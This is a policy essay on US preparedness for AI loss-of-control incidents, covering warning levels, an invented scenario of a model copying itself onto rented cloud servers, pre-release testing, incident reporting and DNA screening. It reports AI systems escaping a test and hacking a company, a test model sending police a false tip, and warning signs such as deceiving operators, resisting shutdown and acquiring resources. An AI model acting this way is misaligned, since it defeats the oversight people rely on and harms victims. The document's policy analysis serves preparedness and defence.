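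Officials are also more aware of the subject than in 2024. In a survey covered in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department, so the survey shows concern in security circles but is weaker evidence about agencies such as FEMA.

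The federal government has not settled who is responsible for handling an AI crisis. In September 2026, Cilluffo and Sellers were still calling for clear federal accountability for the risks of autonomous AI (*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*). Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force the next month, but a group that coordinates policy may not be able to run an emergency response overnight.

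### RAND's stages of a loss-of-control incident

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), takes up the first of the 2024 scenarios. It defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A bank robbery that an agent carried out at a criminal's direction would therefore not count, however much damage the agent did.

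They found problems at each stage. Experts disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which signs would give the best warning. Developers do most of the testing themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment may fail altogether if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The table groups their main recommendations.

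| Stage | For governments | For developers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agree on a definition and criteria; share information; track large computing resources | Build standard tests and make them more reliable |
| Escalation | Consider mandatory reporting; protect whistleblowers; coordinate with other sectors and countries | Write rules for raising the alarm and train staff to use them |
| Containment and mitigation | Strengthen the security of weights and algorithms | Prepare measures that are fast and flexible; show with evidence that systems are safe |

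Governments are responsible for most of the information gathering and coordination, and developers for most of the containment. This division is realistic because a developer knows its own system far better than any agency does. But it makes a government plan dependent on the developer's cooperation from the first hour, so the plan needs to cover what happens if the developer is slow, mistaken or unwilling.

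### Warning levels

IST tried to supply the missing threshold in February 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method that intelligence services use to spot a coming attack, in which analysts list the signs in advance and watch for them. Its seven signs include an AI deceiving its operators, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The paper also sets out a colour-coded scale from 0 to 5.

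The scale sets conditions for each level but does not assign duties to agencies. The last column of the table, which is not part of IST's proposal, illustrates duties a government could attach to each level.

| Level | Main conditions | Duty an agency could take on |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, tests or real use | Keep a current list of contacts at developers and cloud companies |
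| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Follow the test results and draft a plan |
| 2, medium | Several studies point to the same sign, or isolated incidents occur in real use | Name a lead official and a deputy; set up a reporting line |
| 3, high | Incidents follow a consistent pattern, or one system shows two or more signs | Staff the line day and night; rehearse the plan; brief infrastructure operators |
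| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Activate the plan; put decisions on shutdown before the White House |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, correction does not work and harm is spreading at scale | Keep essential services running without the affected systems; begin disaster relief |

Most of the work belongs at the lower levels, for reasons that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give. By Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and at the highest levels they may act faster than people can respond. Loss of control could also happen in a way that nobody listed. An agency that waits for a red alert to name a lead official will be too late.

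The levels are also hard to apply. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test and hacked into an outside company. The test setting suggests Level 1, but the incident did measurable harm, which is a mark of Level 4. Two agencies using the same scale could therefore prepare for quite different situations. IST took no position on the current level when it published the scale, and a government that adopted it would need to name the person who declares the level.

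Definitions cause a similar problem. A Senate bill of September 2025, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, would count a system operating beyond its intended scope as a loss of control. That could include many ordinary malfunctions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a better basis for planning. It sorts cases by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). An agency could send minor cases that the operator can easily stop to an ordinary help desk, and save its emergency plan for cases that are severe or hard to interrupt.

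None of this is unique to AI. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, argued that government and industry needed an agreed way to decide when a cyberattack was serious enough to activate their joint plans. In an AI crisis, other countries would also need to know, and *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when to involve them.

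### The three capacities in the CNAS report

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) addresses an administration that distrusts AI regulation. It argues that a government can prepare without regulating heavily if it builds three capacities.

Situational awareness means detecting new AI abilities and risks and understanding what they mean for security. To support this, CNAS wants enough funding for CAISI, which would be the lead agency on AI risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Agile policymaking means changing government rules quickly when the evidence changes. A working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would prepare contingency plans for particular scenarios, so that officials could choose among worked-out options. Incident response means containing the damage. AI companies would help CISA update its playbooks, public and private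 responders would rehearse together, and a review would follow each incident.

CNAS agrees with critics that policy should not rest on speculative fears alone, but argues that many safeguards take a long time to build, so a government that waits for full evidence will not have them when it needs them. A disaster could also turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. An administration that wants AI to spread quickly therefore has a reason to plan for failures.

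CAISI is a less convincing choice for lead agency. The centre knows frontier models well, but it has little authority of its own, and advising the government on AI risks is a different job from directing several agencies in an emergency. As it is now, CAISI would be better suited to giving technical advice than to leading the response.

Agencies must also choose whether to write new plans or add to existing ones. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China can build on its existing emergency system, "One Plan, Three Systems", which dates from the early 2000s. Wasil and colleagues similarly suggested adding AI to the US National Preparedness System as a first step. Adding to existing plans is better because local responders already know them. But someone at FEMA would have to treat AI as a hazard, and the White House's June 2026 resilience strategy does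 not treat it as one.

### A model on rented computers

Suppose the staff of a cloud company notice that a customer using a false name has rented hundreds of processors and is running a powerful AI model they do not recognise. The model belongs to a US developer that has not released it and did not put it there. At first, nobody knows whether a thief copied the model or the model copied itself without authorization.

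The table covers the first three days. The hours are invented, but the roles come from the agencies' ordinary work and from the October practices described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Hour | Who learns of it | Who would lead | Decision still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cloud company | Cloud company | Whom to call about a model of unknown origin |
| 3 | Developer | Developer | Whether it must tell the government before it knows the cause |
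| 6 | FBI and CISA; also CAISSI and the NSA if the developer tells them | FBI if it looks like theft; otherwise unclear | Who leads while the cause is unknown |
| 12 | White House | Unclear | Who may order the computers switched off |
| 24 | Other cloud companies; allied governments | Unclear | Who may tell them what to look for |
| 48 | States and infrastructure operators | CISA for operators; governors for their states | How much evidence justifies a warning |
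| 72 | Congress and the public | Developer | Whether it may restart similar models without the government's consent |

At hour 0, the cloud company has a contract with a fictitious customer but none with the developer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to specify who must notify whom after an incident. Such terms would help in most cases but not in this one. A single federal phone number would help more, provided the person who answered knew what an unreleased model was and why it mattered.

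At hour 3, the developer recognises its model. Under the October practices, it should first meet any legal duty to report a cyber incident to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily share the rest with CAISSI and the NSA. A legal duty may well apply if a thief broke in, but that is less clear if the model acted alone. A cautious lawyer could advise the company to find out what happened before reporting.

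**Hour 6.** Under the official definition, the National Law Review explains, an action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an outsider secretly gave the model its instructions, the event is not primarily a control incident. Investigators may need weeks to find out whether that happened, so the plan should name one lead agency for cases of unknown cause. The FBI is the natural choice because it already leads on intrusions and can seek warrants. But its powers depend on a suspected crime, so the plan must also say who takes over if no human culprit turns up.

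**Hour 12.** The October practices call for companies to preserve evidence and to shut down undesired activity. When a developer owns the machines, one manager can balance the two. Here the cloud company owns the machines, the developer owns the model, and the FBI wants the evidence. If the machines are abroad, a foreign government also has a say. A plan can establish who makes the request and who speaks for the United States, even where nobody has the legal power to give an order.

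**At hour 24**, other copies of the model may be running elsewhere, and only the other cloud companies can check their own customers. To do so, they need details of the model that the developer has kept secret, possibly from them in particular, since several large cloud companies also build AI models. An agency that could pass on only the details they need, in confidence, would save a day of negotiation between lawyers.

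**Hour 48.** A water utility warned only of a "dangerous AI model" cannot do much with that warning and may ignore the next one. The warning should specify what operators ought to do, such as switching a plant to manual control, and the plan should specify what evidence justifies the request.

At hour 72 of a crisis, the October practices leave the decision to resume work with the company's leadership, once it has verified that containment works. Wasil and colleagues propose that the government halt development of a dangerous system within the first two days. Officials need to choose between these approaches in advance, because a developer that loses its most valuable project for a month will contest the decision.

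The president could settle several of these points without Congress, including whom to call, which agency leads while the cause is unknown, who contacts the other cloud companies, and when to warn operators. A duty to report, a power to order a shutdown, and a veto over restarting may need legislation. Agencies should not delay the points the president can settle while they wait for legislation on the others.

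### Stale plans and paper plans

Critics object that a plan for an imagined event soon goes out of date, and the 2024 paper is a good example. Its section on detection relied on reporting rules that lasted only months longer, and the AI Safety Institute it recommended strengthening has since changed its name twice. Real events also differ from the planned scenario. The first publicly known escape came from a test in July 2026, not from a company that had handed its research over to a model.

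Advocates can reply that names and telephone numbers go out of date quickly but the main decisions do not. The July incident matched none of the three scenarios, but it also raised the question of who tells the victim and who investigates. This is the reasoning behind capability-based planning. However, a plan general enough to last may give the person on duty very little guidance. A short AI annex to the existing cyber and disaster plans would avoid most of this problem. It would cover only the decisions those plans leave open, and an official would review it after every serious incident or major new model release.

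The other objection, that a plan gives nobody legal power and hires nobody, is harder to answer. CISA, which would take many of the calls, has far fewer staff than it used to, and CNAS concedes that the AI Action Plan leaves questions about authority unresolved. The October practices are voluntary, although the National Law Review expects them to become the standard by which courts, insurers and business partners judge a developer's conduct. That may influence companies, but it does not give the government staff to answer calls.

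*Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) presents a method for judging whether a response system will perform as planned, and tries part of it on reports from past disasters. Planners can ask whether each step in an AI plan will perform as planned. If no trained person is on duty at the hotline at night, the response to the rented computers may fail in the first hour, however good the later steps are.

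Advocates answer that writing and rehearsing a plan is how a government discovers such gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND has already run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. But discovering gaps helps only if someone then fills them. Otherwise a plan can do harm, because developers and governors may rely on help that will not come. Each step should therefore name an official, a deputy and the law that lets them act. Where no such law exists, the plan should state plainly that the government can only ask for cooperation.

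## The case for testing models and reporting incidents early

AI companies learn what a new model can do before any government does. Advocates of early testing and reporting want to change this first, because an agency cannot patch systems or run drills against an ability it doesn't know about. They want officials to test the most capable models before release and to be told quickly when a model does something nobody authorized. They also want to block the few physical steps an attacker must take no matter how good the AI model is, such as buying the DNA for a pathogen.

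CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, points out that the US government helped fund and develop earlier emerging technologies, so officials knew more about them. Frontier AI comes from private companies, which may hide new abilities from competitors and hesitate to report accidents that would hurt their reputations. CSET suggests that a body such as the Commerce Department's testing centre collect sensitive findings and pass them to an agency that can act on them, which could be DHS for a jump in hacking ability. Homeland security agencies therefore mostly receive warnings, so their preparation depends on how early and clear those warnings are.

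### Pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409

The June order on AI and security, best known for its cyber-defence deadlines, also created a way for officials to see models early. The White House text sets out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
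3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A cyber benchmark usually gives a model some flawed programs or a simulated network and records how far it gets. This benchmark's tasks and threshold are secret. It also tests only cyber operations, so a model could give real help with a pathogen and never count as "covered". Tests for chemical and biological dangers depend on separate work by the Commerce Department's centre and the national laboratories, which CSET wants to continue.

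The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier outline of the order allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. Industry objected to overregulation, and Trump postponed the signing.

Suppose the tests take ten days, and the warning takes another two to reach CISA and the companies whose software is at risk. Those companies then have 18 days before the model goes to anyone else, or 78 days under the earlier outline. Eighteen days may be enough to patch a web browser, but a hospital could not replace its unsupported equipment even in 78 days.

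The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. A developer can therefore refuse access, or release a model after an alarming test result. But the government can apply pressure in other ways. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days this summer. She suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. This pressure makes the scheme less voluntary than it looks on paper, and harder to challenge, because no published rule sets out what officials may ask of a company.

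Officials finished the framework for this testing by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Companies do not have to publish the results or say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though OpenAI's chief executive said that his company had submitted its model Astra. By early September, several agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

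Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the tests are useful because they give the government a head start on new attack and defence techniques, which it would want to keep private anyway. Homeland security agencies also need a head start, but it helps them only if the warning reaches more than the few people cleared to read the results. The order describes no way for test results to reach a state emergency manager or a water utility.

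De Mooy proposes a reasonable compromise in which officials would publish the abilities that make a model "covered" but keep the test tasks secret. For decades, the government handled encryption exports in a similar way, publishing the key length that triggered a review while keeping its assessment methods classified.

### Who should do the testing

The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so its staff can tell a useful attack from an impressive demonstration and can test a model against classified techniques. But the same work gives the agency a reason to keep some discoveries secret. A flaw that a model finds in widely used software may be valuable against a foreign target, but keeping it secret could leave an American hospital without the patch it needs.

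The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently can't tell whether they qualify.

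Having an extra assessor check every model would use up some of the 30 days. The research centres could avoid this by checking the benchmark between releases and examining a model only when its result is close or disputed.

The obvious civilian alternative is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre, but it is in poor condition. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has stopped publishing its research. The White House recently had the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

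The government can divide testing between agencies. The NSA is the better judge of cyber operations that depend on classified knowledge. A civilian centre should work with the national laboratories to test for biological and chemical dangers, and publish what operators can safely know. CAISI, the existing civilian centre, cannot do this well with $10 million and no permanent head.

### An early-warning system for dangerous abilities

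Test results are of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo written before President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, describes how a company's finding could reach the people who can reduce the danger. It divides those involved into finders, coordinators and defenders.

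Finders are company staff, government testers, hired evaluators and independent researchers. The memo proposes that Congress require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and that everyone else report voluntarily. A report would describe the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computers used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, data and training methods, because a thief could use those to build a competing system.

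The coordinator would be a new office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Its staff would sort the reports and decide who needs to see each one. The memo budgets $8 million for the first year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The memo proposes the bureau mainly because the 2023 order already required developers to report there. That requirement has ended, so CISA, which the memo lists as an alternative, is now a stronger candidate. It already shares threat information with infrastructure sectors, although its staff losses are a drawback.

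Defenders would join working groups, one for each kind of danger. CISA would lead on cyber threats to infrastructure, and the Department of Energy would lead on nuclear weapons. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would be escalated to the president and the National Security Council.

In the memo's example, a company finds that its unfinished model can discover and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems still in use, then arranges a contract for the company and infrastructure operators to find and repair those flaws with the model. The Treasury's clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, now does part of this work, but it handles reports of individual flaws. A report on what a model can do comes earlier and can cover dangers that no software patch would fix.

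The memo sets no minimum time for defenders to prepare. They have only the time between the report and when the ability becomes public or leaks, which may be months if the developer reports during training but is zero if it reports on release day. The closest official figure is the 30 days in the June order, which begin only when a developer chooses to hand over a model. A future law should therefore set a deadline for the developer to report an alarming test result, and a shorter one for the coordinator to pass it on.

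### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they enter technical systems in unintended ways
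- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it again
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a clean audit may mean different things at different companies. For homeland security agencies, the larger weakness is that auditors report to the company's board and none of the accord's four layers requires the company to tell the government about an incident.

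On 3 December the companies set deadlines under the accord, agreeing to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for incident reporting to the government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, so its recommendations are due around 12 February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War, is to build a system for developers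 to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards).

No statute requires developers to use this system, and it is still unclear whether they will have to. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but gave no means of enforcement, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios. The Hindustan Times reports that the charter calls for examining a legal duty to notify the government. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

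Whatever the legal form, CISA and the states should receive the new system's reports from the start. They would have to warn operators and deal with the damage, and a report that stays within the Department of War would not help them.

### What developers must report, to whom and how fast

State and European laws already contain duties that the federal government lacks. The table compares them with the federal requests of October.

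| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practices and task force demand, no statute | AI agents that break their operator's limits, and near-misses; breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | CAISSI and the NSA; a new channel is in preparation | The task force demands disclosure "immediately" |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
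| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, largely as California defines them | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths, major property damage and disrupted infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice gives 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

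Tam explains in *United States* that Illinois adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or pre-release tests nationwide, but none has become law.

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which suits disaster planning well because that office also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. But the threshold for reporting is a problem. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The state laws have firm deadlines but cover mostly grave harm, while the federal practices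 cover much milder events but are not legally binding.

Agencies could learn from milder events before a serious one occurs. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals what failed once. Over time, near-miss reports could show which safeguards catch a straying AI agent and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Emergency planners could use that evidence to decide which scenarios to rehearse.

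A short deadline doesn't guarantee early reporting. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its test models had sent police a false tip. Agencies therefore need rules that require developers to monitor for incidents as well as report them. They also need a way for victims to report directly, since the victim may notice first.

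Congress may supply the missing federal law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points to signs that mandatory incident reporting could win very large majorities in both parties. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, but overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

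### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Testing and reporting cover a model's knowledge and behavior, but an attacker also has to buy materials, and sellers can screen those orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic code will usually order pieces of DNA from a company that makes them to specification. Before production, the company's software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Staff look at any match and check who the customer is and whether the order fits legitimate research. They can then ask questions, refuse the order or call the FBI. The check works the same way whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

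Screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. A customer can split a sequence among several sellers so that none of them sees the whole. Some laboratories have benchtop machines that make DNA, so no seller checks what they produce. AI design tools add another gap because they can rewrite a toxin's sequence until it no longer resembles the entry in the screening database. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that such designs got past screening software, and that a patch then caught most but not all of them.

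US policy has tried to close these gaps through research funding. A 2024 federal framework told recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. That July, the AI Action Plan called for enforcement instead of reliance on sellers' own assurances. Even a strict funding rule would not cover private buyers who take no federal money. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every seller to screen orders. A bipartisan Senate bill early that year proposed that the Commerce Department impose that requirement. The science advisers' report for the Super Intelligence Force covers biosecurity, so it could revisit the issue.

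Universal screening depends less on knowing what the next model can do than anything else advocates of this position propose. It would make one common route to obtaining a pathogen harder with little burden on legitimate researchers, though it would not stop an attacker who gets one from nature or steals it from a laboratory.

### Companies and models outside the schemes

Voluntary schemes apply only to companies that choose to join. A reckless developer can skip the tests, and a company that has fallen behind its competitors has the most reason to do so. Advocates reply that only a handful of companies build frontier models and that most of the leading American ones have signed the accord. Officials can also press them as customers and through export controls. This works as long as the leading developers remain few, American and cooperative. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest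 cloud services, have not signed, and Chinese developers have no reason to give the NSA a model 30 days early. If reporting matters as much as the task force says, Congress should require it.

Openly released models are harder to deal with because anyone can run one without its safeguards and tell nobody. University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices (Matias and Zhang, 2026). A reporting law written for a few large developers would not cover whoever released such a worm. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build on them.

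Advocates reasonably reply that government testers don't need permission to download an open model. Open models also tend to reach the abilities of restricted ones later, so a test of today's best model is also a forecast of what anyone may soon be able to run. This gives defenders time to prepare, though it will not stop the release.

### Delay, leaks and lawsuits

Developers also fear delay and the loss of secrets. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, Google warned against "overbroad disclosure requirements", while Anthropic favoured required testing if evidence showed critical national security risks, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Reporting an incident takes some staff time but need not delay a product. A 30-day review can delay a release, although a developer may be able to run its own final checks during the same weeks.

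The danger of leaks is more serious. Like the clearinghouse's list of unfixed flaws, a collection of reports on unreleased models and failed safeguards would attract foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' early-warning memo would reduce the danger by keeping training methods out of reports, limiting who sees the rest, and exempting sensitive material from public-records requests. An agency that receives a warning rarely needs the full file. CISA, for example, mainly needs to know which kinds of systems a model can break into.

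Companies may worry even more about their lawyers' advice. As Hoefer points out, a candid report shows plaintiffs and prosecutors what a company knew and when. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Some protection makes sense for near-misses, where nobody was harmed and the government would otherwise hear nothing. It should not shield companies from liability for hiding an incident or from lawsuits by people a model harmed, because a company that escapes those costs has less reason to prevent the next incident.

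## The case for general resilience and limits on security agencies

Two groups that rarely work together advise against creating special security programs for AI-enabled threats. One thinks spending the same money on general resilience would save more lives. The other fears that security agencies would misuse new tools and powers.

### Jackson's case for endurance

Brian Jackson of RAND makes one of the fullest arguments for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system with tightly linked parts, small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw and spread before anyone can step in. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to power grids, supply chains and computer networks that already fit this description. Jackson therefore expects damaging AI incidents to become routine,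 most of them well short of catastrophe.

Some outages in late 2026 may fit his forecast. In November, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* noted another weekly rise in cyber incidents. The usual explanations were that AI traffic had overloaded a system or that a hurried patch had crashed it, though Zvi plainly doubted the assurances that nobody had attacked. *In Praise of the Typewriter*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, also linked outages in air travel and Microsoft services to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Neither writer investigated the causes. If they are right, faster patching can itself cause outages, and advocates of hardening should account for that risk.

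Jackson then argues that, in such a world, a country that comes second in what governments call a race to the most advanced AI systems could still end up ahead if it suffers less damage. This is because both the benefits and the damage arrive over many years. He illustrates this with a latecomer whose incidents cost 5% less than the leader's. The table applies his 5% to invented figures, in which each country earns 100 a year from AI and the latecomer starts two years behind.

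| Leader's yearly cost from incidents | Leader's yearly gain | Latecomer's yearly gain | When the latecomer moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about four years |
| 105 | −5 | 0.25 | At once, because the leader loses money from the start |

Small differences in resilience decide who comes out ahead only when incidents consume nearly all the benefits of AI. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the milder futures, and says that incidents so far have done modest harm, mostly to those who caused them. The calculations also leave out the cost of resilience. In the first row, a latecomer that spent more than 1 a year on resilience would never catch up.

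Homeland security agencies need only Jackson's premise that prevention will sometimes fail, so they can set the economic contest aside. Most of the measures he recommends also work before anyone knows what caused a disruption. A utility that can run its pumps by hand does not have to find out first whether a criminal, a foreign government or a faulty AI agent disabled the controls.

### Defences at the point of attack

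Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar policy through different reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they proposed treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies and making resilience the main response to catastrophic risks. They returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute.

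They argue that limits on the best models gain only a few months, because openly available models are at most that far behind the best restricted ones. A government that wanted more time would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but they see no comparable bottleneck for AI. They conclude that the state should strengthen the places where an attack would do its damage, such as hospital networks and companies that sell synthetic DNA.

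Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent comes from software testing. For years, free programs called fuzzers have fed software many odd inputs until something breaks, and they find more flaws than any person could. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in technology were painful, and that for a time teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. They also say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are at real risk now.

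That admission raises a problem of timing. If dangerous abilities spread within months, a county hospital has only months to replace equipment that it has failed to replace for a decade. Limits on models may give the hospital little extra time, but it needs whatever time it can get. The two researchers partly accept this and say that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders longer to prepare.

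They oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they identify by three features: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws has none of these features, while this summer's export-control order against Anthropic arguably had all three.

The journalist Derek Thompson takes the other side in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), where he asks whether AI is normal. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his view, AI is not normal because it develops abilities that even its developers did not expect, and this can justify keeping some products off the market. This is a serious concern for planners, because nobody can build a defence at the point of attack without knowing where the attack will come. Sellers can screen DNA orders, for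 example, because everyone knows that an attacker may need DNA.

Events have since led the "normal technology" camp to revise some of its views. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay published in September 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, concedes that the original argument relied too much on companies taking basic precautions, neglected the dangers of testing and development, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at cyber operations. It calls for urgent work on cyber defence, legal liability for companies whose agents do harm, and better ways to control agents. It still favours defences against specific dangers over a general attempt to stop AI from advancing.

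Narayanan (2026) also says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless and until the trend breaks. His example of such a break is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An agency that relies on his advice should decide now what evidence of a break would make it change course.

### A regional power failure

Two million people lose electricity on a January night. The cause could be an ice storm that brought down the lines, an AI agent that balances the grid and sent bad commands, or an intruder who used AI to break into the control room. The table compares what responders would need in each case. The contrast between a storm and a misbehaving AI system comes from Jackson, and the rest is illustrative.

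| Task | Ice storm | Faulty AI agent | Attacker using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people alive | Generators, fuel, heated shelters, hand-operated water valves | The same | The same |
| Communicate | Radios that work without the grid or the internet | The same, with no hidden dependence on AI | The same, plus a way to prove that official messages are genuine |
| Find the cause | Inspect the lines | Trace which system sent the commands | Trace the intruder and save the evidence |
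| Restore power | Clear trees and repair lines | Stop the agent, run the grid by hand, remove false data | Remove the intruder and watch for a second attack |
| Settle who may act | Familiar rules | Unclear who may cut off a data centre | Police may investigate the crime, but disconnection is again unclear |

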